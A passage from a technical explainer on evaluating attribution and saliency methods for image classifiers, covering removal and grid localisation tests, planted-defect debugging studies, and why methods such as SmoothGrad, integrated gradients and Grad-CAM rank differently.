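These scores depend on the shape of the altered region as well as on the ranking. Restoring a solid patch reveals a recognisable ear or wheel, while the same number of scattered pixels shows up only as dots. Coarse maps therefore have an advantage on insertion, even if they are no more accurate about what the network uses. This could explain part of the improvement Muzellec and colleagues got by filtering fine detail out of the raw gradient.

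The colour of the replacement pixels can reverse a ranking even in a linear model, such as f = 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.9 on a scale from black (0) to white (1).

| Replacement | Drop when x₁ is replaced | Drop when x₂ is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |

x₁ matters slightly more than x₂ when the replacement is black, but not at all when it is grey, because x₁ is already grey. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT reproduce the first row exactly with a black reference and the second with a grey one, so either method can score perfectly or poorly depending on whether the tester chose the same colour. The raw gradient is (2, 1) in both cases and doesn't match even the order of the second row.

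### Locating an object in a grid

Another kind of test places several images side by side instead of altering their pixels. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged images of different classes in a grid and explained one class at a time. Their score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell containing the class being explained. On a two-by-two grid, a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25.

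Grad-CAM does well on such grids, but Rao and colleagues point out that the usual comparison is unfair because Grad-CAM explains a late layer, while most of the other methods explain the input pixels. When they applied the methods at the same layers, much of Grad-CAM's lead disappeared. The lead has to shrink in networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, because in those networks gradient times activation at the last convolutional layer agrees with Grad-CAM.

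Blurring the finished maps greatly improved the pixel-level scores of some methods, including integrated gradients. This blur mixes the attributions of neighbouring pixels, whereas SmoothGrad blurs the network's function.

A small example shows how blurring can help. Suppose the attributions are (3, −1, 3, −1) in the correct cell and (2, −2, 2, −2) in a wrong one. The positive values add up to 6 and 4, so the score is 0.6. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives (1, 1) and (0, 0), which raises the score to 1. The net evidence was already in the correct cell, but the score counts only positive values, so the negative ones had no effect until blurring combined them with the positive ones. A map without negative values would gain little. The improvement is real for someone who wants to know which region supports a class, but the blurred map can no longer single out a pixel within that region.

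Another weakness of an ordinary grid is that it can penalise a faithful map, because the network sees all the cells at once and may use evidence from a neighbouring cell. Rao and colleagues therefore also built networks in which the explained output has no connection to the other cells, so any attribution outside the correct cell is certainly an error.

The raw gradient always passes this version of the test because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation pass for the same reason. Grad-CAM can fail because its averaged gradients can assign importance to activations in a disconnected cell. HiResCAM skips the averaging, so it assigns those activations zero importance.

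This test is weak because a method could score perfectly while ranking the pixels inside the connected cell at random. Guided backpropagation passes because nothing flows back through a missing connection, even though its maps respond little to the class in an ordinary network.

### Planted defects

People often use attribution maps to find out what is wrong with a network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this use in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by planting faults and checking whether the maps revealed them.

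To test whether explanations could reveal reliance on a misleading background, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo. The network learned to rely on the background, and the methods tested could reveal this, but they could not conclusively identify mislabelled training images. When the researchers replaced the weights of some upper layers with random ones, methods that alter the backward rules, such as guided backpropagation, failed to reveal the change, as in the earlier randomisation tests.

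Fifty-four people then judged, from predictions and maps, whether a classifier was ready for use. They relied mainly on the predictions and failed to identify defective networks from the maps. Even a map that contains the right information may be of little use if readers do not know what to look for.

The testers in the background test also knew which fault to look for, an advantage that a real user lacks. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo and other researchers, removed this advantage. The methods were ineffective when users did not know the misleading signal beforehand, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. The maps could also suggest that a network depended on a misleading signal when it did not.

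### Why the rankings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers run the tests, for example from the replacement colour or the layer. But some would remain even if everyone used the same settings, because the tests define importance differently. A function with two redundant clues makes the conflict visible:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 1), the output is 1, and either input alone is enough to keep it at 1. The raw gradient at this point is (0, 0), while integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives (0.5, 0.5).

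| Change to the input | Actual drop | Drop predicted by the raw gradient | Drop predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x₁ by 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Set x₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set both to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting x₂ alone to 0 also leaves the output at 1. The raw gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature alone, and integrated gradients correctly predicts the effect of removing both. No additive map can get all three right, because removing each feature alone changes the output by 0, while removing both changes it by 1. The raw gradient will therefore score higher on tests that remove features one at a time, and integrated gradients will score higher on tests that remove them together.

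Theoretical results can conflict in the same way. Buono and colleagues, in *Not All CAMs Are Complete* (2026), treat completeness as the key to faithfulness and conclude that variants based on SmoothGrad are provably suboptimal because they violate it. Yet SmoothGrad has the lowest possible infidelity when the test changes come from its own noise. Both results can be true because each holds only for its own criterion. Completeness concerns the total change in output from a reference, while infidelity concerns responses to a chosen set of changes.

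A sensible choice of test therefore depends on how the explanation will be used. A grid test at the layer of interest is relevant for finding out which of two animals a classifier is responding to. A removal test with a realistic replacement is more suitable for predicting what happens if part of an image is missing. Neither test shows whether the fine detail in a map is meaningful, and ΔEF measures only how much of that detail has been lost.

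The table lists what each method explains, where its smoothness comes from, its main cost and the strongest evidence in its favour.

| Method | Surrogate | Source of smoothness | Main cost | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | The network averaged over noisy inputs | Blurring the function | The map depends on σ, and strong noise produces unfamiliar images | Lowest possible infidelity for changes drawn from the same noise |
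| Integrated gradients | A path-averaged function, usually lost when one multiplies by the change in the image | Averaging from reference to image | The map depends on the reference and can copy outlines from the image | Attributions account exactly for the change in output |
| NoiseGrad | The average of networks with noisy weights | Shifting the points where ReLUs switch | Each noisy network needs its own pass | Max-sensitivity of 0.022, against 0.059 for SmoothGrad |
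| Guided backpropagation | With one hidden layer, the network without negative output weights; in deeper networks, often none | Blocking negative gradients, though the map is not always smoother | The map hardly changes with the class | Blurring its top-ranked patches lowers confidence more than with the raw gradient |
| Grad-CAM | A linear function of channel totals, different for each image | A coarse grid, enlarged | It can highlight positions the network did not use | Its maps respond to the class and exposed a biased classifier |
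| LRP | For the basic rule, the network itself, multiplied by the image; for the positive-only rule, generally none | Suppressing weak or negative contributions | Positive-only maps converge and lose the class | Several versions beat the raw gradient when top-ranked patches are blurred |
| DeepLIFT | With one hidden layer, a network with smoother activations; in deeper networks, generally none | Average slopes between reference and image | The map depends on the reference and the wiring | It keeps information from later layers that most modified backward rules lose |
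| Softplus swapped in after training | The same weights with smooth activations | A gradual change of slope | The altered network may behave differently from the original | Maps resist manipulation, and one can run the surrogate to check it |
| Softplus used in training | None needed, since the smooth network makes the predictions | A gradual change of slope | Lower accuracy in long training runs, and no explanation of an existing ReLU network | EF falls from 0.390 to 0.202 with no explanation gap |
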